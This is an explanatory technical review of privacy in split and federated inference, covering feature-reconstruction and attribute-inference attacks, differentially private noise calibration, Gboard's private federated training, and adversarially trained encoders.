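# Noise and learned encoders for private split and federated inference: privacy, accuracy and why accuracy varies

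## How devices and servers share a model's work, and what the shared features reveal

Split inference runs one neural network on two machines. A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Training sets the network's internal numbers, called parameters, and inference uses the trained network to answer a query. In split inference, a phone, camera or sensor computes the first few layers and sends the result to a server, which computes the rest and returns an answer. Many papers call this collaborative inference.

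Keeping the raw photograph or recording on the device is a smaller privacy benefit than it looks, because the numbers the device sends are often enough for someone else to rebuild the photograph or work out who is in it. The two main proposed remedies are adding random noise to the numbers before they leave the device and training the device's layers to keep only what the task needs. Researchers disagree considerably about how much each remedy reduces accuracy and how well it protects against a capable attacker.

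### One photograph on two machines

A shopper photographs a packet of tea to find out where to buy it. The service has to recognise the tea, but the picture may also contain a face or a revealing object in the background. *Privacy Adversarial Network* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2019) uses roughly this example to explain the privacy problem.

The phone holds the picture as a vector of pixel values, x, and applies the first layers of the network, f₁, to get a new vector, z = f₁(x). In an image network these layers are usually convolutional, meaning that small filters slide across the picture and respond to local patterns such as edges. The last layer the phone runs is the split point, and its output z is the shared feature. The server applies the remaining layers, f₂, to z and sends back the prediction y = f₂(z), here the name of a product. As *Latency-Optimal Adaptive Split Inference for Privacy-Preserving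 Cloud-Edge-End Collaboration* (2026) points out, cutting the network between layers doesn't change the prediction, because each layer needs only the output of the layer before it. A protection that alters z can change the prediction, which is how it reduces accuracy.

Models are split mainly because devices struggle to run a whole network. *Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2019) lists slow computation, limited storage and battery drain as the obstacles on phones and sensors. *Splitwise* (2025), a system that divides language models between device and cloud, cut energy use for LLaMA-7B by over 77% compared with running everything on the device.

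Sending the whole picture to the server would also relieve the device, but it exposes everything and can use a lot of bandwidth. He and colleagues argue that designers can make the shared feature much smaller than the input, but this holds only for some split points. Hoefler et al. (2026), in *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference*, note that the feature can be larger than the input, which is why working systems compress it. In one of He and colleagues' test networks, the input is a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers, and the first layer has 64 filters. If that layer keeps the picture's dimensions, as such layers usually do, it outputs 65,536 numbers. A very early split therefore leaves the phone little to compute, but it sends more data than the picture itself and, as the attacks below confirm, hides almost nothing.

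Providers also have a reason to split a model, because keeping the later layers on a server means they do not have to give customers the entire model, as Ryu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) observe in *Can Differential Privacy Practically Protect Collaborative Deep Learning Inference for IoT?*

### The server's operator as the attacker

Studies usually assume an "honest-but-curious" server, whose operator runs the agreed layers and returns correct predictions but also studies the data it receives. In 2019, He and colleagues trusted the device completely and let the attacker see only z. *Position Matters* (2026), which attacks vision transformers, a newer kind of image network, still assumes a passive adversary who does not alter the protocol or the predictions.

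This assumption describes a fairly mild attacker. It excludes an operator who sends the phone an f₁ altered to leak information, and it excludes malicious software on the phone. A defence that works under this assumption may not work against those stronger attackers.

How much the operator knows about f₁ matters a great deal, and the papers make different assumptions about it. In He and colleagues' account, the model's owner runs the device and rents a cloud server from an untrusted party, who may or may not know the device's layers. In Ryu and colleagues' account, the cloud provider trains the whole network, splits it, and gives the first part to the client. The provider therefore knows every parameter of f₁, which security researchers call white-box access. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference*, also take white-box access as the case to plan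 for. White-box access seems the right default for commercial services, because a provider who splits a model to keep control of it is also the party best equipped to invert the features.

### Two meanings of federated inference

With more than two parties the arrangement often goes by the name federated inference, and authors use the term for two different things.

In the first, several devices contribute features to a single prediction. *Collaborative Inference over Wireless Channels with Feature Differential Privacy* (Seif, Nie and colleagues, 2024) considers K devices that each capture an image of the same object. Here, device k computes a feature fₖ, the server averages the features as (f₁ + … + f_K)/K, and the rest of the network classifies the average. The parties may also hold different facts about the same person, as a bank and a shop might. In the setting *PRIVEE* (2025) studies,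 each party runs its own small model on its own columns of data, and a coordinator joins the resulting features and computes the prediction.

In the second meaning, separate organisations each own a complete model, and the models jointly answer one query. *Federated Inference* (Seo, Catak and colleagues, 2026) defines the field this way. The models stay fixed, and their owners, who do not trust one another, collaborate by combining predictions. The benefit is that the models together can cover more of a task than any one of them alone. *Enabling Federated Inference via Unsupervised Consensus Embedding* (Hashimoto, Nishio and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a ten-class task in which one device's model is good at classes 0 to 6 and another's at classes 3 to 9.

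The query still has to reach every model. Hashimoto and colleagues describe systems that send every participant the raw input, and others that require every participant to use the same encoder so that one feature works for all of them. Their own method avoids both requirements by having each device learn a translation from its private feature space into a common one and share the translated vector. They assume that features may leave the device because earlier work treats them as less identifying than raw data. Seo and colleagues, by contrast, count a system as federated inference only if nobody sees inputs, parameters or intermediate features in the clear. That definition would exclude Hashimoto and colleagues' method and every form of split inference that sends a readable feature. The term "federated inference" does not yet have a settled meaning. Seo and colleagues tabulate ten recent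 works that use it, on subjects as different as supercomputer scheduling and cognitive theory, and *Private Collaborative Edge Inference via Over-the-Air Computation* (Yilmaz, Hasırcıoğlu and colleagues, 2024) covers both fused views and pooled models.

Federated learning is a different and much better-known technique. In *Federated Learning* (2019), phones train a common model on their own data and send updates to a server, which merges them and sends out the new model for another round. The updates derive from gradients, the adjustments to the parameters that would reduce the model's error on the phone's data. Federated learning builds a model over many rounds, whereas in federated inference the models already exist and each message concerns one query. Both kinds of message leak information. *Lightweight User-Personalization Method for Closed Split Computing* (2026) notes that attackers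 have rebuilt inputs from shared gradients as well. Training and inference can also both occur in one system. In *PRIVEE*, the parties send features and receive gradients during training, and afterwards they send only features.

### Rebuilding the input

A reconstruction attack tries to recover the input x from the shared features z. He et al. first demonstrated such an attack against split inference, and later attacks mostly refine their two methods.

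One method is a search. The attacker knows f₁ and has intercepted f₁(x₀), the feature of a picture x₀ that they have never seen. They start from a plain grey image x, run it through f₁, and measure how far the result lies from the intercepted feature. Then they adjust the pixels a little to reduce the distance, and repeat the step 500 times for an early split point or 5,000 times for a late one. The quantity to minimise is

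‖f₁(x) − f₁(x₀)‖² + λ · TV(x).

The total variation term, TV(x), adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. It steers the search away from speckle that happens to produce the right feature. The weight λ has to grow with the depth of the split, because a deeper feature constrains the picture less and the attacker must rely more on what pictures generally look like.

The other method is to train a decoder. The attacker feeds their own pictures through the device's layers and trains a second network to reconstruct each picture from its features. This requires the ability to query f₁ but no knowledge of its parameters, and once the decoder is trained, reconstructing a new victim's picture takes a single pass. He and colleagues also tested an attacker who can neither query f₁ nor see its parameters. That attacker places a substitute for f₁ in front of the server's layers, trains it until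 the two together classify labelled pictures correctly, and then runs the search on the substitute.

They measured success with the structural similarity index on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes. The index runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means an identical picture, and they treated anything below 0.3 as unrecognisable. Their network had six convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones.

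| What the attacker has | Split after layer 1 | Split after layer 4 | Split after layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge of the device's layers (search) | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.16 |
| Queries, and pictures similar to the training data (decoder) | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| Queries, and only random noise to send (decoder) | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| No queries, similar pictures, known network layout (substitute) | 0.91 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
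| No queries, similar pictures, unknown layout (substitute) | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

After one layer, anyone who can query the device can effectively recover the picture. At the fourth layer, an attacker with a supply of similar pictures did about as well as one with complete knowledge of the network, which undermines any defence that relies on keeping f₁ secret. A deeper split generally made the pictures harder to recover. The one exception in the table was a slight rise in quality from layer 4 to layer 6 for the attacker with the least information, whose results were unrecognisable at every depth. In a separate test on handwritten digits, the quality of the recovered images also fell sharply at the first fully connected layer, where every output mixes all the inputs. He and colleagues therefore advised keeping at least one such layer on the device. Since these layers normally come last,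 following the advice means computing most of the network on the device, which removes much of the reason for splitting it.

The poor results at layer six come from 2019 attacks on tiny pictures, so they are weak evidence that late splits are safe. Qiu and colleagues guide the search with a pretrained image generator, and report better reconstructions from deeper networks and larger images than earlier attacks achieved. Fan (2026), in *What Does the Server See?*, uses the same kind of matching to reconstruct the text a client gives a split language model. *Conditioning Source and Velocity* (2026) develops the technique partly for a benign purpose, to help people who need to look at what a camera sent.

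### Guessing a trait

An attacker may want only a single private fact about the person in a picture, such as their identity or race, rather than the picture itself. In this attack, called attribute inference, the attacker gathers features from people whose trait they know, trains an ordinary classifier to predict the trait from the features, and applies it to everybody else's features.

Liu and colleagues ran this attack on an app that recognises what a driver is doing from a photograph taken in the car. The driver wants to keep their identity private. When the phone sent the raw image, the app identified the behaviour correctly 98.2% of the time, and an attacker identified the driver 93.6% of the time. When the phone sent features from an ordinary network instead, the app was still right 96.1% of the time, and the attacker 65.6%. The trial used only 80 images of ten drivers, so these percentages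 are imprecise. But random guessing among the 26 drivers in the full dataset would succeed about 4% of the time, and no plausible error could explain so large a difference, so the features the network learned for recognising behaviour also revealed identity.

Features learned for one task often reveal other attributes. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, cite an experiment by Song and Shmatikov in which features from a network that classifies gender also revealed race. A low reconstruction score is therefore not enough to show that features are private, because a classifier can still identify a person from a list using features too poor to reconstruct a recognisable face.

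### Differential privacy and its local version

Reconstruction scores and guessing rates describe particular attackers. Differential privacy offers a bound that holds for all of them. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, start from a database with one row per person and a trusted curator who answers questions about it through a randomised procedure M. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every two databases D and D′ that differ in one person's row, and for every set S of possible outputs,

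Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

Including one person's record in the database can change the probability of any output only by a limited factor, which is set by the privacy budget ε. Suppose an observer thinks D and D′ are equally probable before seeing the output. With ε = 0.1, the output can raise their confidence in the right one to at most about 52%. With ε = 1 the maximum is 73%, and with ε = 5 it is above 99%, so the bound rules out very little. Seif and colleagues use a common relaxation that adds a small constant δ to the right-hand side.

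Split inference has no trusted curator, since the party that collects the data is the one under suspicion. The local version of the definition fits this case. Each device applies a randomised procedure R to its own data before sending anything, and for any two possible inputs x and x′,

Pr[R(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[R(x′) ∈ S].

*What Can We Learn Privately?* (2008) calls such a procedure a local randomizer. The local condition is stricter than the ordinary definition, and *Locally Private Learning without Interaction Requires Separation* (2018) notes that an algorithm that meets it also meets the ordinary definition with the same ε. For the shopper, x and x′ are any two photographs the phone might take. A server that receives R(x) cannot tell with much confidence whether the photograph showed the shopper's kitchen or a stranger's, but the same bound also limits how well it can tell tea from coffee.

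### A query is not a training record

Both definitions are called differential privacy, and people often confuse what each one protects. Suppose a hospital uses a differentially private training method to train a network on photographs of skin lesions. The finished network depends very little on any single patient in the training set, so those patients have a privacy guarantee. That guarantee doesn't cover a new patient who sends the network a photograph, because the photograph wasn't used in training. Noise added on the new patient's phone protects the photograph they send, but it doesn't protect the people whose pictures were used to train the network.

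Protecting the query is harder. Dwork and Roth describe the purpose of differential privacy as learning about a population while learning nothing about an individual. A study may show that smoking causes cancer, and a smoker's insurer may act on it, but the study would have reached the same conclusion without that smoker. Such studies can tolerate noise because it largely cancels out over thousands of records. A diagnosis from one photograph is about an individual, and the noise is added to only one feature, so there are no other records to cancel it out.

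An ε therefore means little until one knows what may differ between D and D′. This varies between papers, so their ε values are not comparable. The US standards agency NIST introduces its guidelines on differential privacy in terms of people whose information appears in a dataset. Ryu and colleagues apply the dataset wording to split inference, where inputs "differ in only one data item", although a single photograph is not obviously a collection of items. Seif and colleagues define the neighbouring case by removing one device's feature from the pool. Yilmaz and colleagues aim to protect the participants' models.

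### Three answers in dispute

Encrypted inference, in which the server computes on data that its operator cannot read, would remove the exposure but requires heavy computation. Most work on phones and sensors focuses on methods that need less computation, and researchers disagree about which of three approaches is best.

Some researchers favour noise. In their approach, the device clips the feature to a fixed size and adds randomness in proportion to that size, which gives a stated ε but obscures useful information as well as private information. Others favour learned encoders, and train the device's layers against simulated attackers so that the feature keeps information about the driver's behaviour but not the driver's identity. This reduces accuracy less, but the evidence for its privacy is usually only that the attackers tested against it failed. A third group combines the two, using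 an encoder to discard what the task does not need and then adding noise to what is left. Seif and colleagues give one reason to expect this order to help: reducing the feature's dimensions also reduces its sensitivity, the amount by which one input can change it, so less noise is needed.

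## The case for calibrated noise

The main argument for noise is that a designer can prove a limit on leakage before any attack. *Not Just Privacy* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) makes this argument for ARDEN, which it describes as the first system to apply differential privacy at inference. Earlier designs transformed features before sending them and relied on that for protection. Wang and colleagues thought the remaining risk of disclosure was serious enough to need a proven guarantee.

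The definition doesn't depend on a particular attack, so the limit applies to future attacks as well as current ones. It also holds when the attacker knows every parameter of the device's layers and the exact distribution of the noise, and only the random numbers have to stay secret. This guarantee matters in commercial split inference, where the provider usually has white-box access.

Calibrated noise also does not require the designer to decide in advance what is private. To train an encoder that hides identity, the designer has to specify identity as the secret and collect examples labelled with it. Local differential privacy makes any two photographs hard to tell apart, so it protects the face, the address on an envelope and any details the designer did not think to list.

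If R(x) satisfies the condition with budget ε, so does g(R(x)) for every function g that does not use x again. This property is called post-processing, and it lets the server clean up the noisy feature without weakening the user's protection. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, calculate how much this helps in a simple case. If the entries of a feature vary around zero with variance w² and the noise has variance σ², multiplying the noisy feature by w²/(w² + σ²) also multiplies its expected squared error by that factor. An attacker can make the same correction, but the guarantee already covers this.

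Finally, privacy budgets add up by known rules, so a user who sends several features can calculate a limit on the total leakage. Reconstruction scores from separate attacks cannot be combined this way.

### From the clipping bound to the noise

A device that protects a feature with noise goes through these steps:

1. It runs its layers on the input and gets z = f₁(x).
2. It clips the result, multiplying z by min(1, C/‖z‖), where ‖z‖ is the length of the vector. The clipped feature is never longer than C.
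3. It takes the sensitivity, Δ, to be 2C, because two vectors of length C are furthest apart when they point in opposite directions.
4. It works out the scale of the noise from Δ and ε.
5. It draws a separate random number for each entry of the feature, adds them, and sends the sum.

Clipping is necessary because it is very hard to calculate how far a deep network's output can move when its input changes. Wang and colleagues point out that a cautious estimate would require so much noise that the feature would become useless. Clipping replaces the unknown distance with a limit the designer chooses. Seif, Egan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversary-Aware Private Inference over Wireless Channels*, also clip the feature before adding noise, but they work with a single device and compress the feature between the two steps. Compression can stretch some differences between features, so they multiply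 2C by the largest likely stretch.

Designers mostly choose between two kinds of noise. The Laplace mechanism draws each random number from a distribution with density e^(−|t|/b)/(2b), which has a sharp peak and long tails. It satisfies ε-differential privacy when b = Δ₁/ε, where Δ₁ is the largest possible difference between two features, measured as the sum of absolute differences between their entries. The Gaussian mechanism draws from the normal distribution and measures the difference by Euclidean distance. It satisfies only the relaxed definition, which includes the small constant δ.

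For the Gaussian mechanism, the textbook formula for the standard deviation is

σ = Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

Suppose the device clips features to length 1, so that Δ = 2, and takes δ = 0.00001. For ε = 1 the formula gives σ = 9.7. Balle and Wang note that the standard proof covers only ε below 1, and that the formula asks for more noise than necessary when ε is small. They derive an exact condition instead. The mechanism satisfies the definition if and only if

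Φ(Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) − e^ε · Φ(−Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) ≤ δ,

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. A computer can solve this for σ in a moment.

| Budget ε | σ from the textbook formula | σ from the exact condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.7 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

At ε = 1, the textbook noise value is safe but larger than necessary. At ε = 10, it is slightly too small, and the actual δ is more than twice the intended one. The shortfall grows as ε rises, so anyone working with large privacy budgets should use the exact condition.

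This noise is large compared with the feature, which has length 1 at most. At ε = 1, each entry receives noise with a standard deviation of 7.5. If the features for tea and coffee pointed in opposite directions, as far apart as clipping allows, a server choosing between the two would be right about 55% of the time at ε = 1 and 84% of the time at ε = 10. No attacker can tell any two photographs apart more accurately than that.

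For long features, the Laplace mechanism needs considerably more noise than the Gaussian. If two features of 784 numbers are again clipped to length 1, the absolute differences between them can add up to as much as 2√784, or 56. At ε = 10, the Laplace mechanism then needs b = 5.6, which is a standard deviation of 7.9 per entry, against 1.0 for the Gaussian. In return, the user gets a guarantee without δ.

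### Masking and noise-aware training

In Wang and colleagues' system, the phone holds the first three layers of an image network pretrained on a general collection of pictures. These layers stay fixed, and the provider adapts only the server's part to each new task.

The phone first masks the input by setting a share μ of its items to zero. Users can choose the items, for instance to blank out a sensitive area, or let the phone pick them at random. The phone then runs its layers and clips the resulting feature by its largest entry instead of its length. If that entry exceeds a bound B, the phone scales the whole feature down until the entry equals B. Wang and colleagues suggest setting B to the median of the largest entries over the training data, so that about half of all features get scaled down. The phone then adds Laplace noise. It can do this after any of its layers and run the remaining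 layers on the noisy values. On handwritten digits, accuracy varied only between 97.2% and 98.0% with the choice of layer.

Random masking lowers the budget a little. If two inputs differ in only one item, and masking removes that item with probability μ, then in those cases the outputs have the same distribution. The budget falls from ε to

ln[(1 − μ)e^ε + μ].

With 10% masking, a budget of 0.75 becomes 0.70.

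Wang and colleagues state budgets between 0.7 and 9.8 for their five tasks, but the protection is weaker than it appears because their proof treats the phone's output as a single number. Two different photographs can produce features that differ in every entry, and the budgets of the entries then add up. A feature of 1,000 numbers with a budget of 0.7 each could have a total budget of 700. Ryu and colleagues also calibrate their noise entry by entry. Their clipping bounds ranged from about 230 to 16,400, depending on the dataset and the split point, so one can infer little about privacy from a noise scale without also knowing the bound.

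The part of the design with the most lasting value is noise-aware training. An ordinary server network has only ever processed clean features and does badly on noisy ones. Wang and colleagues therefore train it to minimise

λ · J(z) + (1 − λ) · [J(z̃) + J(z̃ + r)],

where J is the classification error, z a clean feature, z̃ the same feature with noise, and λ a weight between 0 and 1. The vector r is a further disturbance of fixed length in the direction that raises the error fastest. They include it because no training run can cover every possible draw of the noise, and a network that copes with the worst disturbance nearby should cope with most of the others. The training uses public data of the same kind as the users' data. By the post-processing property, it leaves the guarantee unchanged.

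On photographs of house numbers, the split network was 91.2% accurate without noise. With noise, its accuracy was 40.9% after ordinary training and 90.0% after noise-aware training. The amount of accuracy recovered differs between datasets. Ryu and colleagues agree that adding noise on the device without retraining the server makes the service perform poorly.

Noise-aware training ties the server to a particular amount of noise. Accuracy was usually highest near the level used in training, and for small λ it was unexpectedly low when the phone added no noise. Wang and colleagues assume that users and provider agree on the level beforehand. They found that using a different level changed accuracy by less than ten percentage points in most cases, so users have limited freedom to choose their own budget.

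### Devices that share the noise

Several devices that look at the same thing can divide the noise between them. Radio signals sent at the same moment on the same frequency add up in the air, and engineers normally take care to keep them apart. In their 2024 work on cameras that pool features, Seif and colleagues use the effect to compute the sum. Each of K cameras clips its feature zₖ, adds its own Gaussian noise nₖ, and adjusts its transmission so that all the signals arrive equally strong. After rescaling, the server has

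Σ wₖzₖ + Σ nₖ + receiver noise,

where wₖ is the weight of camera k, normally 1/K. The server never receives any camera's feature separately.

The variances of independent noise add up, and each camera's privacy depends on the total noise. If the sum needs noise with standard deviation σ, each of K equal cameras only has to add noise with standard deviation σ/√K. With twelve cameras, that is 29% of what one camera would have to add alone. The weights also help, because a camera whose feature has a weight of one twelfth can change the result only one twelfth as much.

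Seif and colleagues simulated twelve cameras placed around objects of 40 kinds, such as sofas and tables. With features of 784 numbers, the server classified 51% of objects correctly at ε ≈ 4 and 83% at ε = 10. Letting a camera send nothing when a small on-device model was uncertain about the object raised accuracy at ε ≈ 4 to 56%. But sending nothing still reveals something about the feature, so the camera must also add noise to its uncertainty score, which requires privacy budget beyond that used for the feature.

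This guarantee is narrower than the local one. Because neighbouring cases differ by only one camera's feature, a small ε hides what that camera contributed, but not the object, which the other eleven cameras also see. If the object is a person's face, the average of twelve views still describes that face. The scheme makes most sense when the cameras belong to different people who each want to hide their own view. The scheme also depends on the server receiving only the sum. A receiver placed next to one camera might pick up mostly that camera's signal, protected by less than a third of the noise. The single device in the 2025 paper has no partners, so it must add all of its privacy noise itself.

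### Averaging over many users

Noise has done best in federated learning, where phones train a common model and send updates instead of features. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, describe the procedure that Google uses for its Android keyboard, Gboard. In each round, a phone trains the current model briefly on its own data and calculates the change in the parameters, uᵢ. It clips this update to length C. The server adds up the updates of n phones, adds Gaussian noise once, and divides by n:

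(1/n) · (Σ uᵢ + noise with standard deviation zC).

Here z is the noise multiplier, which sets the strength of the privacy.

One phone can move the sum by at most C, however many others take part. The noise needed to hide that phone therefore does not grow with n, and after the division the noise in the average is zC/n. If the phones do not trust the server and each adds noise of its own at full strength, the sum contains n separate draws. These partly cancel, so their total grows only as √n, and the noise in the average is zC/√n. For z = 7, the noise in the average is as follows:

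| Phones in the round | Server adds noise once to the sum | Every phone adds its own noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 C | 7 C |
| 100 | 0.07 C | 0.7 C |
| 6,500 | 0.001 C | 0.09 C |

A single query in split inference corresponds to the top row, because there is only one feature.

Xu and colleagues tested the 1/n rule by training models with 500 phones per round and a noise multiplier of 0.54, then with 6,500 phones and a multiplier of 7. The noise in the average is the same in both cases, but the noise masking each phone's contribution is thirteen times as large in the second. On more than three language tasks, final accuracy was about equal or slightly better with the larger groups.

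Features can benefit from averaging too when they are used for training. In *Learning from Differentially Private Neural Activations with Edge Computing*, Mao, Yi and colleagues have a phone compute the first layer of a face-recognition network and add Gaussian noise before a nearby server trains the rest. The noise is meant to stop the server from telling whether a particular labelled picture is in the user's collection. Because the network learns from many pictures, errors in individual features can partly cancel out.

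### Google's keyboard models

Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, showed why a keyboard needs this kind of protection. They attacked federated training of Gboard's next-word model and recovered, with high accuracy, the words a user had typed, and much of their order. Adding noise to individual updates did not stop the attack. The table above suggests this is because noise that barely affects an average of 6,500 updates hides very little in a single update.

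Xu and colleagues report on more than twenty Gboard models. They give ε directly for seven that re-rank candidate words while a person types, each trained with 6,500 phones per round and a noise multiplier of 7. For these models, ε ranges from 5.13 for Russian to 9.56 for European Portuguese, at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. The difference comes mainly from how often each phone takes part, since every round it joins uses more of its privacy budget. Google estimated 6.63 million eligible phones for Russian and 0.83 million for European Portuguese, so the European Portuguese phones took part more often. A timer on each phone enforces a wait of at least two days between turns.

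The noise did little to reduce these models' performance. In live tests, the private next-word networks for five European languages clearly beat the simpler word-count models they replaced. The private networks for US English, Brazilian Portuguese and Indian English did about as well as networks trained without differential privacy. Google now requires differential privacy for every new Gboard language model.

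The guarantee has limits that ε does not show. It applies to each device, so a person who types on two phones has weaker protection, and it leaves out the privacy loss from a modest amount of tuning. It also protects users against people who inspect the finished model, but relies on the server's operator to add the noise honestly. For two of the models, Google added secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server, but training became notably slower.

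Later versions reached stronger guarantees. Google usually reports them as ρ, the parameter of zero-concentrated differential privacy, a variant that suits Gaussian noise. A smaller ρ again means stronger protection. One improvement was to correlate the noise across rounds. *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (McMahan, Xu and Zhang, 2024) explains that the finished model depends on the running total of all updates, so the server can remove in later rounds part of the noise it added in earlier ones. Replacing an older form of correlated noise with a better one lowered ρ for one production model from 0.52 to 0.24, with every other setting unchanged. The better form needs a lot of memory and a good forecast of how the training will go, so McMahan and colleagues developed another that performs almost as well without either.

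In 2026 Google changed the system so that phones encrypt and upload their training data instead of computing updates. Only approved programs inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of the server's processor, can decrypt the data. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) had suggested that such hardware might come to play a larger role. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a ρ of 0.215 for the production English model, against 0.641 under the old system, with no measurable change for users. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, ε falls from about 7.5 to about 4.1. Much of the gain comes from having all the data before training begins, which lets the program give every phone the same number of turns and space them as widely as possible.

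Outsiders can now read the published program and check that it adds the noise. However, what people type leaves the phone in encrypted form, and its safety depends on hardware that Daly and colleagues acknowledge has known weaknesses. Noise still limits what the released model reveals, but it does not hide the uploads from the server's operator.

### A hundred frames from one camera

A keyboard model uses a phone's data a few times over several weeks, whereas a camera may send features several times a second. The privacy budgets for frames of the same person add up.

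Suppose a doorbell camera sends 100 frames of one visitor. It clips each frame's feature vector to length 1 and adds fresh Gaussian noise with σ = 7.5, so that each frame has ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The simplest composition rule adds up the ε and δ values of all the frames, which gives a total of ε = 100 and δ = 0.001.

For Gaussian noise, an analysis by Balle and Wang gives a much better figure. They consider the privacy loss, which is the logarithm of how many times more probable an output is under one input than under another. When the two inputs' features lie a distance D apart, this loss follows a normal distribution with mean D²/(2σ²) and variance D²/σ². Independent losses add, so releasing 100 frames is equivalent to a single release with a larger sensitivity. Each frame's features can differ by up to 2, so the whole sequence can differ by up to √(100 × 2²) = 20. Using this sensitivity,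 Δ = 20, in the exact condition gives the totals below, with δ still at 0.00001.

| Noise per frame (σ) | ε for one frame | ε for 100 frames, simple addition | ε for 100 frames, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 1 | 100 | about 14 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 1,000 | about 284 |

If the visitor stands still, the 100 features are nearly identical apart from the noise, so an attacker can average them to reduce the noise's standard deviation from 7.5 to 0.75. If the attacker is choosing between two possible visitors whose features are as far apart as clipping allows, they would be right 55% of the time with one frame and 91% of the time with the average of 100.

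The budgets do not add up in this way when the frames show different people. Wang, Chen and Wang (2022), in *Privacy-Preserving Security Inference Towards Cloud-Edge Collaborative Using Differential Privacy*, state that if separate mechanisms work on parts of the data that do not overlap, the total ε is the largest of the individual values. A hundred users who send one frame each therefore keep their own budgets. The rule does not apply to the parts of a single feature, because they all come from the same picture. Wang, Chen and Wang divide a fixed total budget for the feature among the outputs of the different filters.

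To keep the doorbell's total at ε = 1, the camera would have to raise the noise to σ = 75 for every frame. Averaging 100 such frames of a motionless visitor reduces the noise to σ = 7.5, so the whole sequence would give the server no more information than one frame at the original setting.

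## The case for learned encoders

Noise affects every number in a feature in the same way. When a camera in a car sends a feature that describes both the driver's face and the position of their hands, noise strong enough to hide the face also obscures the hand position. Supporters of learned encoders think a network can do better by learning from examples which information the task needs and leaving out most of the rest. If they are right, an encoder should reduce accuracy less than noise does at the same measured privacy, meaning that the attacks that have been tried fail equally often.

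To get this result, the device's layers have to learn to produce a different feature. Each number in an ordinary feature usually mixes information about the face with information about the hands, so deleting the private numbers wouldn't work.

### Training against simulated attackers

The Privacy Adversarial Network, or PAN, which Liu and colleagues built for phones, consists of four neural networks:

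- The encoder turns the picture x into the shared feature z. It is the only part that runs on the phone.
- The task classifier predicts the answer from z, for example what the driver is doing. It stands in for the service's own model.
- The attribute attacker predicts from z a trait that the user wants to hide, such as the driver's identity.
- The reconstruction attacker is a decoder that rebuilds x from z.

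Each of the last three has an error. For the two classifiers it is the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct label. For the decoder it is the squared difference between the picture and its reconstruction. The encoder learns to minimise

λ₁ · (task error) − λ₂ · (reconstruction error) − λ₃ · (attribute error).

Because of the minus signs, the encoder's loss falls as the attackers' losses rise, and the three weights set how much each goal counts. With λ₃ = 0, the encoder defends only against reconstruction, so the designer does not have to specify a secret to protect.

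Training takes one small batch of examples at a time and goes through four steps:

1. Adjust the encoder and the task classifier to lower the task error.
2. Adjust the attribute attacker to lower its own error on the encoder's current output.
3. Adjust the reconstruction attacker in the same way.
4. Adjust the encoder and the task classifier to lower the combined loss.

Liu and colleagues run the first three steps three times for every run of the fourth, so that the attackers keep adapting as the encoder changes. If the attackers never changed, an encoder could succeed against them just by rearranging the feature, without removing any of the private information.

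Subtracting the attribute error rewards the encoder for making attackers wrong, when the aim is to leave them uncertain. If an attacker is always wrong about a trait with two values, anyone can reverse its answers and be right every time. Retraining the attackers in every round reduces this problem. *InfoDecom* (Deng, Lu and Duan, 2025) describes an earlier method, ML-ARL, that avoids it by training the encoder to push the attacker's guesses towards equal probabilities.

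### The driver study

Liu and colleagues tested the finished encoder with a separate set of attackers, including several classifier designs and a decoder that mirrored the encoder layer by layer. In the driver app, attackers identified the driver much less often from PAN's features than from raw images or ordinary features.

| What the phone sends | Driver's behaviour recognised | Driver identified |
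|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 98.2% | 93.6% |
| Features from an ordinary network | 96.1% | 65.6% |
| PAN's features | 99.1% | 23.1% |

PAN led to about 34 fewer correct identifications than ordinary features, a drop large enough to take seriously even with only 80 test images. Its 0.9 percentage point gain in task accuracy over raw images amounts to less than one image, so this trial can't show that PAN improves accuracy. The trial does suggest that PAN can hide most of the identity information with little or no loss of task accuracy. Some identity information remained, because identification still succeeded more often than the roughly 4% expected from random guessing.

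Liu and colleagues also compared PAN with noise on six applications, and there too its accuracy sometimes exceeded that of an ordinary network.

### Why removing information might help

In theory, discarding information can't improve the best possible classifier, and Liu and colleagues call the gain in accuracy surprising. They explain it by dividing a picture's content into a part that is necessary and sufficient for the task and an unnecessary part that may happen to correlate with the answer in the training data. An ordinary network learns from both. Training against attackers pushes the encoder to discard the unnecessary part, including private details and some misleading clues.

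In their example, a network distinguishes buses from sailboats. Most buses in the training pictures are on roads and most sailboats are on water, so the network may learn to rely on the background. It will then do badly on a sailboat being towed along a road. An encoder that has learned to drop the background avoids this mistake.

Liu and colleagues offer this as an interpretation and say the effect still needs rigorous formal treatment. The argument also assumes that the part the task needs isn't itself sensitive. This is plausible for a bus but less so for a driver, whose way of holding the wheel might reveal both what they are doing and who they are. If the explanation is right, the gain should shrink as the training data become more varied, because accidental clues would then be less reliable.

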